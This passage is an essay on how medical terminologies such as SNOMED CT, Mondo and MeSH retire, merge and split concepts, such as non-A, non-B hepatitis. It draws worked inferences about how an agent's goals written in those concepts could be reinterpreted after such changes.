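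Probably only a small minority of retired concepts have no successor. The three retirement reasons that explicitly allow for no successor account for about 18% of SNOMED CT's retired concepts, and many of those concepts do have one. *A Validation Tool (VaPCE) for Postcoordinated SNOMED CT Expressions* describes a check of 868 codes for types of cancer, which researchers had built from SNOMED CT concepts in 2021. By 2024, 161 of the codes contained a retired concept. The researchers found an equivalent for all 79 retired concepts, and an expert confirmed them. Types of cancer are probably easier to match than vague or administrative concepts, though.

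### Four causes of change

A link to a successor doesn't show why the old concept was retired. Ceusters and Smith (2006), in *A Realism-Based Approach to the Evolution of Biomedical Ontologies*, complained that curators tracked what had changed but rarely recorded why. One system they examined could distinguish 27 kinds of change, such as adding or merging concepts, but had nowhere to enter a reason. They wanted editors to separate four causes: "changes in the underlying reality", "changes in our scientific understanding", "reassessments of what is relevant for inclusion in an ontology", and encoding mistakes by curators. The table adds what each cause would mean for a goal, which is again an inference.

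| Cause | Example | Effect on a goal that uses the concept |
|---|---|---|
| The world changed | Doctors stopped performing ice pick lobotomies | The goal is still clear and may already be achieved |
| Scientific understanding changed | Biologists moved a bacterium to a different genus | The goal may need translating |
| Relevance changed | SNOMED International ruled waiting lists out of scope | The goal is unaffected, but the agent must keep its own copy of the concept |
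| Someone made an encoding mistake | Editors entered the same drug twice | The goal is unaffected once the agent uses the corrected entry |

Of the four reasons for retiring a concept, only a change in scientific understanding resembles an ontological crisis. An agent that knew a concept had been retired for one of the other three reasons could handle the change without reinterpreting its goal.

When Ceusters and colleagues looked for these causes in SNOMED CT, they often couldn't tell which applied. In January 2007, editors had retired the entry for the bacterium *Ehrlichia risticii* as outdated and replaced it with *Neorickettsia risticii*. Nothing in the release showed whether the old species had died out, evolved into a new one or never existed as described. The researchers had to consult other sources to learn that a 2001 recommendation had moved the organism to another genus because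 the old classification was flawed. Editors also retired the entry for a capsule of the HIV drug saquinavir three times between January 2003 and July 2005, reinstating it twice in between. They did so because they kept changing their minds about whether it duplicated another entry, not because of any change in the drug's availability or the science.

Ceusters and colleagues therefore proposed recording both when each concept was valid in SNOMED CT and when it was valid in reality. Ice pick lobotomy would be valid in reality from 1946, when Freeman first performed it, to 1967, regardless of when SNOMED CT listed it. *Ehrlichia risticii* would have a period of validity in SNOMED CT but none in reality, because on the current view the organism never belonged to that genus. If an agent with the goal of reducing *Ehrlichia risticii* infections had only the SNOMED CT dates, it could see new cases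 fall to zero after January 2007 and conclude that it had succeeded. Having both periods would let it tell that the bacterium still existed under another name.

Ceusters and Bona illustrate the same confusion with a simulated aquarium that is supposed to match a real one. If a new, color-blind curator writes color names on the simulated fish, that doesn't mean the real goldfish now have "orange" written on them.

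Any recorded cause is a judgment that may be wrong. Ceusters and Smith propose a scoring system in which editors regrade old versions as they learn more. In their example, editors correct an entry that failed to refer to what they had intended, and believe they have removed its only error. Later they decide that there was never anything for it to refer to, and delete it. When they regrade the earlier versions, the original entry has four errors and the corrected one has three.

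SNOMED CT has since improved by requiring editors who retire a concept as outdated to note their evidence. But "outdated" still covers concepts retired because of different kinds of change, such as Freeman's operation and *Klebsiella ornithinolytica*, a bacterium that biologists moved to the genus *Raoultella* after studying its evolutionary relationships. A person can tell these cases apart by reading the notes, but a program that uses only the coded reason can't.

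In June 2026, SNOMED CT retired "gender identity disorder" and twelve related concepts as outdated. This case doesn't fit neatly under any of the four causes. SNOMED International explains that doctors now distinguish gender identity, which they don't consider pathological, from any distress that comes with it. This is at least partly a change in what doctors think should count as a disorder. The possible replacements are "gender dysphoria", which is still listed as a disorder, "gender incongruence", which is listed only as a finding, and their subtypes. If an agent with the goal of making the old disorder rarer chose "gender incongruence" as the nearest match, it would try to reduce something that doctors no longer regard as an illness. "Gender dysphoria" is probably closer to what a well-meaning person who set that goal wanted, but the agent can't learn this by measuring which concept is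 most similar, because it needs to know why anyone wanted fewer cases.

### Acting on a goal with a missing term

A nearest-match rule always returns an answer, however bad the best candidate is. The curators' practice suggests that an agent should be able to return several candidates or none. In those cases the agent still has to choose an action, and the difficulty is deciding which one.

Suppose its utility function is a sum, *U*(*s*) = *V*(*s*) + *W*(*s*), where *V* is still well defined but *W* depends on a concept with no known successor. The simplest repair is to put a fixed number *k* in place of *W*. The expected utility of each action *a* is then

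Σ P(*s* | *a*) · (*V*(*s*) + *k*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) · *V*(*s*) + *k*,

because the probabilities add up to 1. Every action's score changes by the same amount, so the agent ranks its actions as if *W* had never existed. This is true whether *k* is zero or minus a billion. If a hospital's agent had to balance waiting times against costs and lost the concept of waiting, it would simply cut costs.

If *W* is undefined in only some states, the choice of *k* does matter. A high *k* would draw the agent toward states where part of its goal makes no sense, and a low *k* would make it avoid those states even if they were what people wanted.

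When there are several candidates, the agent can do better by looking for actions that are good under all of them. In the hepatitis example, it can screen donated blood, which helps on either reading, but it should ask somebody before spending the money on clean water instead. When there are no candidates, the agent could keep the original wording and the reason the term was retired, carry on with the parts of its goal that still make sense, and avoid irreversible steps that the missing term might have ruled out. But it may have trouble telling which steps those are, so a person would still have to decide what the term should now mean.

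Leaving a term undefined is a bigger problem for an agent than for a curator. *SNOMED CT Inactives Fact sheet v1.0*, a guide for England's National Health Service, doesn't require anyone to recode old entries whose concepts have been retired. The entries remain visible, and a researcher who needs them years later can work out what they meant. An agent that puts off deciding which patients to call in for liver checks leaves those patients unchecked while it waits for someone to answer its question, and some of them may get worse.

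## What happens when concepts are merged or split?

Editors merge two concepts when they find that both mean the same thing, and they split a concept when they find that it covers several things. A program can usually apply a merge to twenty years of old records overnight, but after a split somebody has to look at each record.

### Merging in the Gene Ontology

Before merging one concept into another, editors following Gene Ontology's *Merging Ontology Terms* check what uses the concept to be retired, as they do before any other retirement. If biologists have been using it to mean something different from the surviving concept, the editors should either consider retiring it without a merge or ask for a review of the records that use it. Matching definitions are therefore not enough to justify a merge.

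One merge can force another. If editors merge process X into process Y, and the ontology also contains "regulation of X" and "regulation of Y", the editors have to merge those two as well, because they now mean the same thing. Outside databases such as InterPro, which sorts proteins into families, assign Gene Ontology concepts automatically, so somebody has to warn their staff about the merges.

Merging terms can also break old links. In one case, the retired term GO:0048126 had a "replaced_by" link to GO:0030722. When an editor tried to merge GO:0030722 into GO:0007312, an automatic check failed because the link now led to an identifier that no longer had its own entry. The fix was to point the link at GO:0007312.

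Either concept can survive a merge. Editors favor the one with the better label, definition or place in the hierarchy, and may also consider which is older or has more records. The other concept's identifier becomes an "alternative ID" of the survivor, so people can still look up the old code. Its label becomes a synonym, which editors must mark as exact, broad, narrow or related, with "related" as the safest choice if they are unsure. A label marked "narrow" may just have been a poor name for the right definition, but it may also mean that the old records were more specific than the concept they now belong to.

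This type of merge loses more information than an ordinary retirement. The retired "ribosomal chaperone activity" still has its own entry, with its definition and the reason editors withdrew it. According to OAK's manual, a merged concept loses its entry and everything in it except what an editor copied to the surviving concept. Anyone who later suspects the merge was a mistake has to find an old release to see what the concept meant. Mondo's current procedure avoids this by keeping a separate entry for the retired concept. Mondo also gives users two months to object before a merge.

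### A link that should hold forever

In SNOMED CT, editors who retire a duplicate give it a "same as" link to the concept they keep. SNOMED International's *SAME_AS* describes such pairs as "true semantic duplicates, for all time". The link is symmetric, and anything that turns out to be true of one concept is also true of the other. A "replaced by" link guarantees neither, as the case of end-stage renal disease showed.

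Many of the duplicates date from the creation of SNOMED CT, when its builders combined an earlier version of SNOMED with the British Read codes. They first gave every British code a new identifier, so any condition on both lists ended up with at least two. Polyotia, or having an extra ear, had five. The builders immediately recognized two of these as duplicates and marked them as retired when adding them. The other three were "Polyotia", "Supernumerary ear" and "Supernumerary external ear". Deciding that these mean the same thing takes medical judgment, since an ear also has internal parts, and the builders did not do so until 2008.

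Editors still create duplicates by accident. In January 2018 they added "Fracture of spine due to birth injury", although "Fracture of spine due to birth trauma" had been in SNOMED CT since 2002 and was right beside it in the hierarchy. They retired the new concept six months later. A researcher who searched for only one of the two during those months could have missed some babies with the injury.

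When two concepts are duplicates, SNOMED International tells editors to prefer keeping the one with the more specific name, because people who use the codes see the names and not the logical definitions. This advice makes sense, but it is somewhat at odds with linking the two concepts as exactly equivalent, since some doctors may have chosen between them because one name was more specific.

### Duplicates that weren't quite the same

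An older version of Mondo's guide to merging warned that "many seemingly identical classes have different implicit semantics". As a result, it said, merges frequently produced loops in the hierarchy or unintentionally made two concepts equivalent.

Suppose an editor takes "heart disease" and "cardiac disease" for synonyms and merges them. But "cardiac disease" came from a source that used the phrase only for certain disorders of the heart muscle, so an earlier editor had placed it below "heart muscle disease", which is itself below "heart disease". After the merge, heart disease and heart muscle disease are each a subtype of the other. Reasoning software infers that the two are the same, so every patient with a faulty valve is classified as having a disease of the heart muscle. The loop is useful because it alerts the editor to a difference in meaning that the labels didn't show. Had the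 earlier editor placed "cardiac disease" somewhere else, the merge might have gone through without any warning.

Mondo's standard example of a duplicate is "mitochondrial disease", which editors retired in favor of "inborn mitochondrial metabolism disorder". Specialists mostly use the shorter name for inherited disorders, so the merge is reasonable. However, some early HIV drugs damaged the mitochondria of people born with healthy ones. If a hospital filed such a patient under "mitochondrial disease", an automatic update would wrongly change the diagnosis to an inborn disorder.

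A merge can also unintentionally damage other concepts. Ceusters and Mullin, in *Expanding Evolutionary Terminology Auditing with Historic Formal and Linguistic Intensions*, traced how the position of each SNOMED CT concept changed over 34 releases. "Bacterial sepsis" was below "Septicemia", which was below several concepts about infections of the blood. Editors then removed "Septicemia" as a duplicate. From the January 2014 release onward, "Bacterial sepsis" was no longer below seven more general concepts, including "Infection of bloodstream", "Infectious agent in bloodstream" and "Bacterial infection by site". It had presumably been connected to them only through "Septicemia". A hospital that searched for "Infection of bloodstream" and everything below it would have stopped finding its patients with bacterial sepsis.

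Ceusters and Mullin think that the editors were most likely right to remove "Septicemia" and that the seven parents disappeared by mistake. But the mistake may instead have been to treat "Septicemia" as a duplicate. "Septicemia" traditionally means an infection of the blood, while doctors now use "sepsis" for a dangerous reaction of the body to an infection anywhere, such as in the lungs. Blood tests find no bacteria in many of these patients. In the same release, "Bacterial sepsis" gained two new parents that fit the newer meaning, "Systemic inflammatory response syndrome" and "Inflammatory disorder". If "Bacterial sepsis" now has that meaning, the editors were right to drop the bloodstream parents.

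### Splitting an ambiguous concept

If a concept has several possible meanings, SNOMED CT's editors retire it as ambiguous and give it a "possibly equivalent to" link to a successor concept for each meaning. SNOMED International's *POSSIBLY_EQUIVALENT_TO* requires that every old record can be moved to one of these successors without adding to or losing any of the original code's meaning, and that no other concept fits the record better.

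"Contusion, scrotum or testis" can be properly split into "Contusion of scrotum" and "Contusion of testis", because every patient with the old code had a bruise in at least one of those places. SNOMED International contrasts this with a hypothetical split in which the second successor is "Contusion, genital organs". That split would also cover every patient, but those with a bruised testis would all be recorded under the vaguer concept, and a search for injuries of the testis would miss them.

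Real data had errors in both directions. An old concept for removing part of the tear-producing apparatus had two successors that referred only to an "operation", so the update would have lost the fact that the surgeon removed something. The old concept "Anthrax" had two successors, the current "Anthrax" and "Inhalational anthrax". The second link fails the test because it adds that the patient breathed in the bacteria, which was not in any of the old concept's names. Anthrax usually infects the skin, so anyone who picked the second successor without further evidence would probably also have been wrong.

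In the contusion example, a record that moves from "scrotum or testis" to "testis" gains a detail that the original code didn't contain. SNOMED International seems to assume that the doctor had one of the two in mind and the code didn't record which. That is plausible for most bruises, but "scrotum or testis" would have been exactly right for a doctor who couldn't tell, and a patient with both injuries needs both codes.

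SNOMED International's standards also differ on how complete the list of successors must be. Under its *Draft Editorial Guidance*, the successors together should mean exactly what the old concept meant. The January 2026 rules allow editors to leave out a meaning that doesn't belong in SNOMED CT, and to list only one successor if the other has little clinical use. A record that used the old concept with the omitted meaning then has only a wrong successor.

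The draft guidance treats splits caused by new science separately. If researchers discover that what they took for one organism is two, editors use "possibly replaced by" to indicate that none of the successors matches anything the old concept meant. Users should therefore be able to choose a concept that isn't on the list. Non-A, non-B hepatitis fits this pattern better than the contusion one. Nobody had the concept of hepatitis C or hepatitis E in 1980, so a doctor who wrote that diagnosis then wasn't undecided between the two.

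### Moving a label instead

Sometimes a concept looks ambiguous only because it has a wrong synonym. SNOMED CT once had a concept "Homo sapiens" with the synonyms "Man" and "Woman". Editors retired it as ambiguous, with links to "Man", "Woman" and the species as possible equivalents. Yet the concept's full name was unambiguous, and under SNOMED International's principles only the full name determines what a concept means.

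SNOMED International therefore proposed to withdraw only the misleading labels in such cases and keep the concept. Each withdrawn label would get a "refers to" link to the concept it describes, so "Woman" would point to the concept for a woman. SNOMED International would still have to withdraw this particular "Homo sapiens" concept, but only because SNOMED CT had another concept for the species. The withdrawn concept would get a "same as" link instead of a three-way choice. Editors do the same with misleading labels under the January 2026 rules. If "Removal of device" has the synonym "Replacement of prosthetic device", they withdraw the synonym and keep the concept.

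This saves a lot of work because no one has to review the old records, but it assumes that users meant the full name. A nurse who selected the label "woman" was recording that the patient was a woman. If the hospital's system stored only the concept's identifier, the record now shows only that the patient was human. If the system also stored the label she chose, a program could follow the "refers to" link to recover what she meant.

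### How Mondo splits a disease

Mondo's *SOP Splitting Terms* sets out a slow procedure for splitting a concept. Editors reserve identifiers for the new concepts and check whether major users depend on the old one. These users include ClinGen, an American program that evaluates the evidence linking genes to diseases. The editors then announce the split and wait for two release cycles. If nobody objects, they create the new concepts, retire the old one and merge it into one of the new ones. This merge could undo some of the earlier care, because a program that follows the resulting link would send every old record to the same new concept.

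In *Splitting Classes*, Vasilevsky (2020) distinguishes two situations. The first often starts with a change in OMIM, a catalog of genetic disorders. For example, OMIM had an entry for permanent neonatal diabetes, which begins in the first months of life and doesn't go away. It later renamed that entry "permanent neonatal diabetes 1" and used the original name for a group of related forms. Mondo's old concept could then mean either the group or its first member, so Vasilevsky tells editors to retire it and create a new concept for each. Editors also have to divide the synonyms and the links to other databases between the new concepts, which requires judgment because an entry in another database may describe the general disease but mention a gene that causes only one form.

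Vasilevsky calls the other situation "budding". Researchers found that Imerslund-Gräsbeck syndrome, an inherited failure to absorb vitamin B12, has two genetic forms. The editors can keep the old concept and add the two forms below it. In the guide's example, the whole syndrome and its first subtype have the same identifier, MONDO:0009853. This is presumably a slip, but the same confusion between a concept and its subtype makes the diabetes case troublesome.

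More recent rules use this gentler method for requests from ClinGen. In *ClinGen lumping and splitting*, Toro (2025) explains that Mondo tries to represent every view on whether to lump diseases together or split them, and doesn't decide which is right. When a ClinGen panel argued that OMIM's "alpha-thalassemia", an inherited blood disorder, covered several diseases, the rule was to add them as subtypes and keep the original. Another panel considered two inherited eye diseases, retinitis pigmentosa 20 and Leber congenital amaurosis 2, to be one disease. Mondo kept both and added a shared parent, "RPE65-related recessive retinopathy", named after the gene involved.

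Under this approach, all the old records stay true, and editors can remove the additions without losing anything if the experts change their minds. However, two laboratories may file identical patients at different levels of the hierarchy. The approach also helps only where the old concept was a sound general category. Adding subtypes to "Anthrax" works well, but adding them to "MI" would put a heart attack and a leaking valve under a meaningless parent category.

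### Why a split needs evidence about each record

Under the draft guidance, hospital users shouldn't need to review the replacement after a "same as" link. After a "possibly equivalent to" link, the software has to display all the successors, and the user has to decide which one matches what the doctor originally meant.

The difference is easy to write down. If editors merge *A* and *B* into *C*, the update is a function of the old code alone:

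*f*(*A*) = *f*(*B*) = *C*.

If they split *O* into *S*₁ and *S*₂, no such function gives the right answer for every record, because some records with the code *O* belong to *S*₁ and others to *S*₂. The update has to take a second input,

*g*(*O*, *e*) = *S*₁ or *S*₂,

where *e* is evidence about the individual case. For a patient who received the diagnosis of non-A, non-B hepatitis in 1985, *e* might be a stored blood sample, or a note that the patient had recently had a transfusion. If the hospital has no such evidence, a program can only guess.

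One type of split doesn't need *e*. When SNOMED CT's editors retire a concept of the form "X with Y", they give it "partially equivalent to" links to both parts, and every record that used it gets both codes. A program can safely add both codes as long as "with" means the patient had both. But the January 2026 rules use the same link for "and/or", and in that case adding both codes could record a disorder the patient never had.

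Undoing a merge is a split. If a hospital overwrites every *A* and *B* with *C* and the editors later decide that *A* and *B* were different, the hospital needs evidence about each patient to determine which code applies. It can easily avoid this by storing the original code next to the new one.

### What became of non-A, non-B hepatitis

The main vocabularies treated the old diagnosis differently. The US National Library of Medicine (NLM) indexes medical articles with a list of subject headings called MeSH. The heading with the identifier D006526 was "Hepatitis, Viral, Non-A, Non-B" from 1980 to 1991 and became "Hepatitis C" in 1992, according to the entry *Hepatitis C* in DeCS, a multilingual version of MeSH. Cimino ruled out exactly this renaming six years later. NLM's *Hepatitis, Viral, Human* (2025) still advises anyone looking for articles with the old heading to search for hepatitis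 C.

The library also introduced a heading for hepatitis E in 1992. NLM's *Hepatitis E* (2025) lists "Epidemic Non-A, Non-B Hepatitis" as a synonym. *Discovery of Hepatitis E and Its Impact on Global Health* recounts that this phrase became known through a 1980 article by the gastroenterologist Mohammad Khuroo about a waterborne outbreak in Kashmir. Any articles about such outbreaks that indexers filed under the old non-A, non-B heading now appear in searches for hepatitis C but not in searches for the hepatitis E heading.

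The renaming is easier to defend for articles than it would be for patients. A reader can discard a paper on Kashmir from the results for hepatitis C in seconds. A patient whose file says "hepatitis C" because of the same shortcut might undergo tests and considerable worry before anyone corrects the file.

The version of ICD-10 published by the NHS puts acute non-A, non-B hepatitis under "Other specified acute viral hepatitis", separate from hepatitis C and hepatitis E. This puts one residual concept inside another, but it avoids guessing which virus was responsible. SNOMED CT kept "Hepatitis non-A non-B" as a type of viral hepatitis until January 2019, according to Find-A-Code's *Hepatitis non-A non-B*.

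A split into hepatitis C and hepatitis E would probably fail SNOMED International's test, because some old records fit neither. Some cases remain unexplained even with modern diagnostic tests. *Identification of sapovirus GV.2, astrovirus VA3 and novel anelloviruses in serum* cites earlier studies in which 3.8% to 33.9% of hospital patients with acute hepatitis had none of types A to E. A complete split therefore needs a third successor for unexplained cases, which would be another residual concept.

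### A goal after a merge

Curators don't attach values to their concepts, so applying any of this to a goal is an inference. All the numbers from here on are invented. Suppose an agent's goal gives it 1 point for each case of bilharzia it prevents and 0.2 points for each case of schistosomiasis, because the people who wrote the goal didn't know that these are the same disease. When the editors merge the two concepts, the agent can update its records automatically. But its goal now gives one disease two values, and a case can't be worth both 1 point and 0.2 if whatever is true of one concept is true of the other.

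The agent could take an average. If its files contain 300 cases under the first name and 700 under the second, the average value per case is

(300 × 1 + 700 × 0.2) / 1,000 = 0.44.

With this value, the old cases add up to 440 points, the same as before the merge, but the agent's choices may still change. Suppose one program would prevent 100 cases that doctors would have called bilharzia, and another would prevent 300 that they would have called schistosomiasis. Under the old goal, the first program scores 100 and the second 60, so the agent picks the first. After the merge, each case has the same value *v*, so the programs score 100*v* and 300*v*, and the agent picks the second for any positive *v*.

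If the two values differed only by mistake, this is an improvement, since the agent now prevents three times as many cases of the same disease. The choice of *v* still matters when the agent compares the disease with others. If a case of malaria is worth 0.5 points, it counts for more than a case of schistosomiasis when *v* is the average, 0.44, but only half as much when *v* is 1.

The right value depends on where the two numbers came from. If one author knew the disease well and gave it 1 point, and another had barely heard of it and gave it 0.2, the agent should probably use 1. But perhaps local doctors wrote "bilharzia" only for patients with serious damage to the bladder or liver. In that case, the two names distinguished severe cases from mild ones, and the old goal gave severe cases a higher value. The agent should then keep valuing a severe case at 1 and a mild one at 0.2, using the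 patient's condition to tell them apart. It can't learn from the merge that doctors used the names differently, and if it has overwritten the original codes, it may also have deleted the evidence.

### A goal after a split

Suppose the goal gives the agent 1 point for each case of non-A, non-B hepatitis it prevents. In the files that the goal's writers used, 80% of the patients turned out to have had hepatitis C, 5% hepatitis E and 15% neither. The agent can pay for blood screening, which would prevent 100 cases of hepatitis C, or for clean water, which would prevent 400 cases of hepatitis E. The table compares three ways of dividing the original point.

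| Rule | Value of a hepatitis C case | Value of a hepatitis E case | Score of blood screening | Score of clean water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value all successors fully | 1 | 1 | 100 | 400 |
| Value only the main successor | 1 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Weight by frequency in the files | 0.8 | 0.05 | 80 | 20 |

An agent that values all the successors assumes that the authors wanted to prevent illness, whichever virus caused it. The agent also does this by default if editors keep the old concept and add the new ones below it, as Mondo does, because a goal attached to a parent concept covers everything under it. This is dangerous because the goal grows whenever someone adds a subtype. In the 1990s researchers found a new virus in patients with unexplained hepatitis, and one team named it hepatitis G. Later studies indicated that it probably doesn't cause hepatitis. An agent that had accepted it as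 a successor, and counted infections as cases, would have worked hard to prevent infections that are probably harmless.

Valuing only the main successor assumes the authors had one disease in mind, so it keeps the referent fixed. The National Library of Medicine made the same choice when it renamed its heading. That choice is right if the authors were worried only about transfusions.

It is hard to find a purpose that weighting by frequency fits, because a common disease already counts for more when there are more cases to prevent. Suppose there are 10,000 cases in the same proportions, and the agent could prevent a tenth of the cases of each disease. It would prevent 800 cases of hepatitis C and 50 of hepatitis E, a ratio of 16 to 1. With the frequency weights, the scores are 640 and 2.5, a ratio of 256 to 1, so the rule penalizes hepatitis E twice for being rare. The weights also depend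 on whose files the agent has, as any list of known patients does.

The agent can properly use the frequencies to decide what to do about a single old record. Suppose a liver check is worth 1 point for a patient with hepatitis C and nothing for anyone else. If the agent knows only that a patient from these files had the old diagnosis, inviting that patient is worth 0.8 points on average. The frequencies measure the agent's uncertainty about which virus the patient had, but they are very little evidence of what the authors wanted when they set the goal.

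A better rule would use the probability *p* that the authors cared about all the successors rather than hepatitis C alone. If a case of hepatitis C is worth 1 point on either reading, a case of hepatitis E is worth *p* points on average. Clean water then scores 400*p* and blood screening scores 100, so clean water is the better choice if *p* is above 0.25. To estimate *p*, the agent needs evidence about the authors, such as where they worked and what else they spent money on. If they ran a blood bank, *p* is probably well under 0.25. If they ran the health service of a region with regular outbreaks from bad water, it is probably much higher.

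## How does a rule written in old concepts run on a new ontology?

SNOMED International's *History Supplements*, part of the guide to its query language, explains that patient records must keep their original codes for legal reasons, even after editors retire the concepts. An ordinary query returns only active concepts, so it misses these records.

The hospital can run the query on old releases of SNOMED CT, in which those concepts were still active, or run it on the newest release and use the historical links to add retired concepts to the results.

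### Old releases or the newest one

Whether to query an old release or translate old concepts into current ones depends on the question. In SNOMED International's *Historical Analytics*, a working group recommends using old releases to check whether doctors followed the guidelines of their day. Old releases also suit forensic work, where the answer has to match what the same query would have returned on a particular date. For comparing records from different years, the group recommends translating old concepts into current ones where possible.

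The newest release usually gives better answers to medical questions because editors have had time to correct mistakes. If an old release had a disease under the wrong parent, running the query on that release repeats the mistake.

But historical links exist only for retired concepts, so they don't help when editors move an active one, as they did with "Bacterial sepsis". A search for "Infection of bloodstream" finds "Bacterial sepsis" only in releases from before the move. SNOMED International points out that, of its approaches, only querying each release handles such moves. Comparing counts between successive releases also shows when patients dropped out of the results.

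It can be hard to pick the right old release, though. Patient-record systems generally don't store which release was installed when a doctor made an entry, and it was probably not the latest one at the time. A query that uses today's concepts also stops making sense on old enough releases. A 2015 release has no concept for COVID-19, and a concept that did exist then may have had hardly any subtypes. The working group suggests checking that the number of subtypes looks reasonable.

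A merge is a reason to distrust older results as well, since earlier searches may have included only one of the duplicates.

A program can't reliably reconstruct the historical links by comparing two releases. Schäfermeier, Beger and colleagues, in *Tracking Changes for Inter-Version Interoperability in Heterogeneous Evolving Medical Terminologies*, tried this on the German lists of diseases and procedures, where each new version contained an average of 325 merges and 212 splits. Their program treated each split as unrelated additions and deletions, because nothing in the two versions showed that the new concepts were meant to refine the old one. When they gave it the publisher's table of links, it identified every merge and split correctly.

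### Three settings for old codes

SNOMED CT's query language has an option that adds retired concepts to the results. The software first runs the query on the newest release, which gives a set *R* of active concepts. It then adds every retired concept that has an acceptable link to something in *R*:

*R* ∪ {*x* : *x* has a link of a type in *L* to some *y* in *R*},

where *L* is the set of link types the user accepts. Users can list the types themselves or choose one of three standard settings.

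| Setting | Links it follows | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| HISTORY-MIN | Links to an exact equivalent: "same as" and "moved from" | Clinical decision support |
| HISTORY-MOD | Also links to several concepts that together match the old one, or to one that is close enough to be useful, such as "replaced by" | Research and clinical audit |
| HISTORY-MAX | All links, including "possibly equivalent to" | Finding patients whose files a person will then review |

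In SNOMED International's example, a clinical system counts patients who have had any type of referral by searching for "Referral to service" and every concept below it. The count includes "Referral to radiology service" but misses 738,090 patient records that use the retired concept "Refer to Radiology department". Editors have joined the two radiology concepts with a "same as" link, so HISTORY-MIN is enough to recover these records.

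A doctor who wants to find every patient with any type of breast pain, and who will read the files before acting on them, needs HISTORY-MAX. Some patients' files contain the retired concept "Unilateral mastalgia", meaning pain in one breast, which has "possibly equivalent to" links to "Pain of left breast" and "Pain of right breast". HISTORY-MAX follows these links to find the patients, whom the stricter settings miss.

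The match is safe for this search because pain in either breast is breast pain. If the doctor had searched only for pain in the left breast, HISTORY-MAX would have returned the same patients, and many of them would have had pain on the right. The risk therefore depends on the query as well as the type of link. If *S*, the set of possible successors, is complete, an old record certainly belongs in the results when all of *S* lies inside *R*, and may or may not belong when only part of *S* does. HISTORY-MAX accepts the record in both cases, and HISTORY-MOD rejects it in both. For many purposes, it would be better to accept a "possibly equivalent to" link only when every successor is in *R*, but none of the three standard settings does this.

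All three settings miss retired concepts that have no link, so a hospital that wants its old "awaiting" codes in a report has to add them by hand.

### Chains of links

Editors sometimes retire a concept's successor too, which leaves a chain of two links. SNOMED International has rules for combining the two into one. The rules cover links such as "was a", which connects a retired concept to its former parents.

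| Link from A to B | Link from B onward | Resulting link from A |
|---|---|---|
| Same as | Same as | Same as |
| Same as | Replaced by | Replaced by |
| Replaced by | Same as | Replaced by |
| Replaced by | Replaced by | Replaced by |
| Same as, or replaced by | Possibly equivalent to | Possibly equivalent to |
| Same as, or replaced by | Was a | Was a |

A chain of links is no more exact than its least exact link. For example, a hundred "same as" links and one "replaced by" link combine into a "replaced by" link.

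Suppose a hospital's oldest records use "end-stage kidney disease", which editors retired as a duplicate of "end-stage renal disease". They then replaced "end-stage renal disease" with "chronic kidney disease stage 5", as they really did in June 2026. Finally, they retire that concept as ambiguous and list two possible successors, stage 5 with dialysis and stage 5 without it. (The first and last steps are invented.) The links combine as follows:

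1. "Same as" followed by "replaced by" gives "replaced by", so stage 5 replaces the oldest concept.
2. "Replaced by" followed by "possibly equivalent to" gives "possibly equivalent to", so the oldest concept may be equivalent to stage 5 with dialysis or to stage 5 without it.

A search for stage 5 with dialysis now finds the oldest records only under HISTORY-MAX.

This chain is less exact than any of its links. The two successors cover every patient with stage 5, since a patient either is on dialysis or isn't. But neither fits the transplant patients who counted as having end-stage renal disease and may never have belonged under stage 5. The combined link is still called "possibly equivalent to", but users can't rely on it as they would on an ordinary link of that name.

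One combination of links, "same as" with "moved from", is still unsettled. When a national organization takes over a concept, its new concept gets a "moved from" link back to the retired one, whereas most historical links point from old to new. Suppose A is the same as B, and C has a "moved from" link to B. The editors propose that C should also count as moved from A, but they mark this rule "work in progress". If B had replaced A instead, A would get an ordinary "replaced by" link to C. Because "moved from" links point backward, SNOMED International advises software developers to store them together with the "same as" links.

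The rules also depend on editors having chosen the right link. SNOMED International's *REPLACED_BY* reports 213 "replaced by" links between concepts with identical names, such as two concepts both named "Acute cecitis". Most of these are presumably duplicates, but HISTORY-MIN ignores them because of the link type.

Links that are too broad can do more harm. Psychiatrists once used "No diagnosis on Axis II" for patients who had no personality disorder or other condition on that axis. The concept's "replaced by" link leads to "Psychological finding", so a researcher who searches for psychological findings with HISTORY-MOD also gets patients recorded as having no Axis II diagnosis. SNOMED International lists this link among those that editors seem to have used as intended.

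### A test on half a million patients

British family doctors used Read codes before they moved to SNOMED CT, and medical researchers had built hundreds of lists of these codes to find patients with particular diseases. In *Translating and evaluating historic phenotyping algorithms using SNOMED CT* (2022), Elkheder, Gonzalez-Izquierdo and colleagues tested whether such lists still find the same patients after translation. They ran the old and new versions on the records of 500,000 patients and took the Read lists' results as the correct answer.

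Precision is the share of patients found by the new list who were also on the old one. Recall is the share of the old list's patients whom the new list still finds. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

It is 1 if both lists find exactly the same patients.

The study compared several methods for diabetes, asthma and heart failure. The simplest takes one concept and everything below it. The most laborious searches all the labels for relevant words, and the results are then reviewed by hand. F1 was above 0.93 every time, but the methods made different mistakes. For diabetes, the simple method had a precision of 0.999 and a recall of 0.880, so it missed about 3,400 of 28,233 patients. The hand-reviewed list missed only about half as many, but its precision was 0.921. It included the concept "Diabetes mellitus screening", which added 1,820 people, some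 of whom may have had a negative test. The F1 scores were close, at 0.936 for the simple method and 0.931 for the hand-reviewed list, even though the first is much better for avoiding false alarms and the second for finding everyone.

The researchers then translated lists for 276 diseases with a partly automatic method. For each list, a program scored candidate concepts by how well each concept and everything below it matched the old codes. "Bronchiectasis", a widening of the airways, covered its whole list but also brought in Kartagener syndrome, an inherited disorder that the old list left out, so its precision was 0.83. The broader "disorder of bronchus" also covered the whole list, but with a precision of 0.05. The researchers reviewed the best candidates and chose one if its meaning matched the disease.

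They found a suitable concept for 257 of the 276 diseases, and in 151 cases it was the program's first choice. Of the 257 translations, 135 had an F1 above 0.9, including 29 that selected exactly the same patients as the old list. The other 122, nearly half, scored 0.9 or lower. Sometimes no single concept worked because the old list combined different diseases or was a residual concept, such as "other hemolytic anemia".

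These scores measure agreement with the old lists, which may have been wrong. The researchers couldn't read the doctors' notes, so some patients counted as errors may have had the disease.

The records also contained retired SNOMED CT concepts, and the researchers used the NHS's Query Table to add them. This table lets users search for a retired concept at its original place in the hierarchy. It also grades each link's reliability from 0 to 3. A grade of 0 means the old concept is always a subtype of the current one, and a grade of 3 means the old concept had at least two distinct meanings.

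This scale is more useful for running a rule than one based on equivalence. A retired concept belongs in a search for asthma patients if it is a type of asthma, even if it doesn't mean the same as "asthma".

### When the whole vocabulary changes

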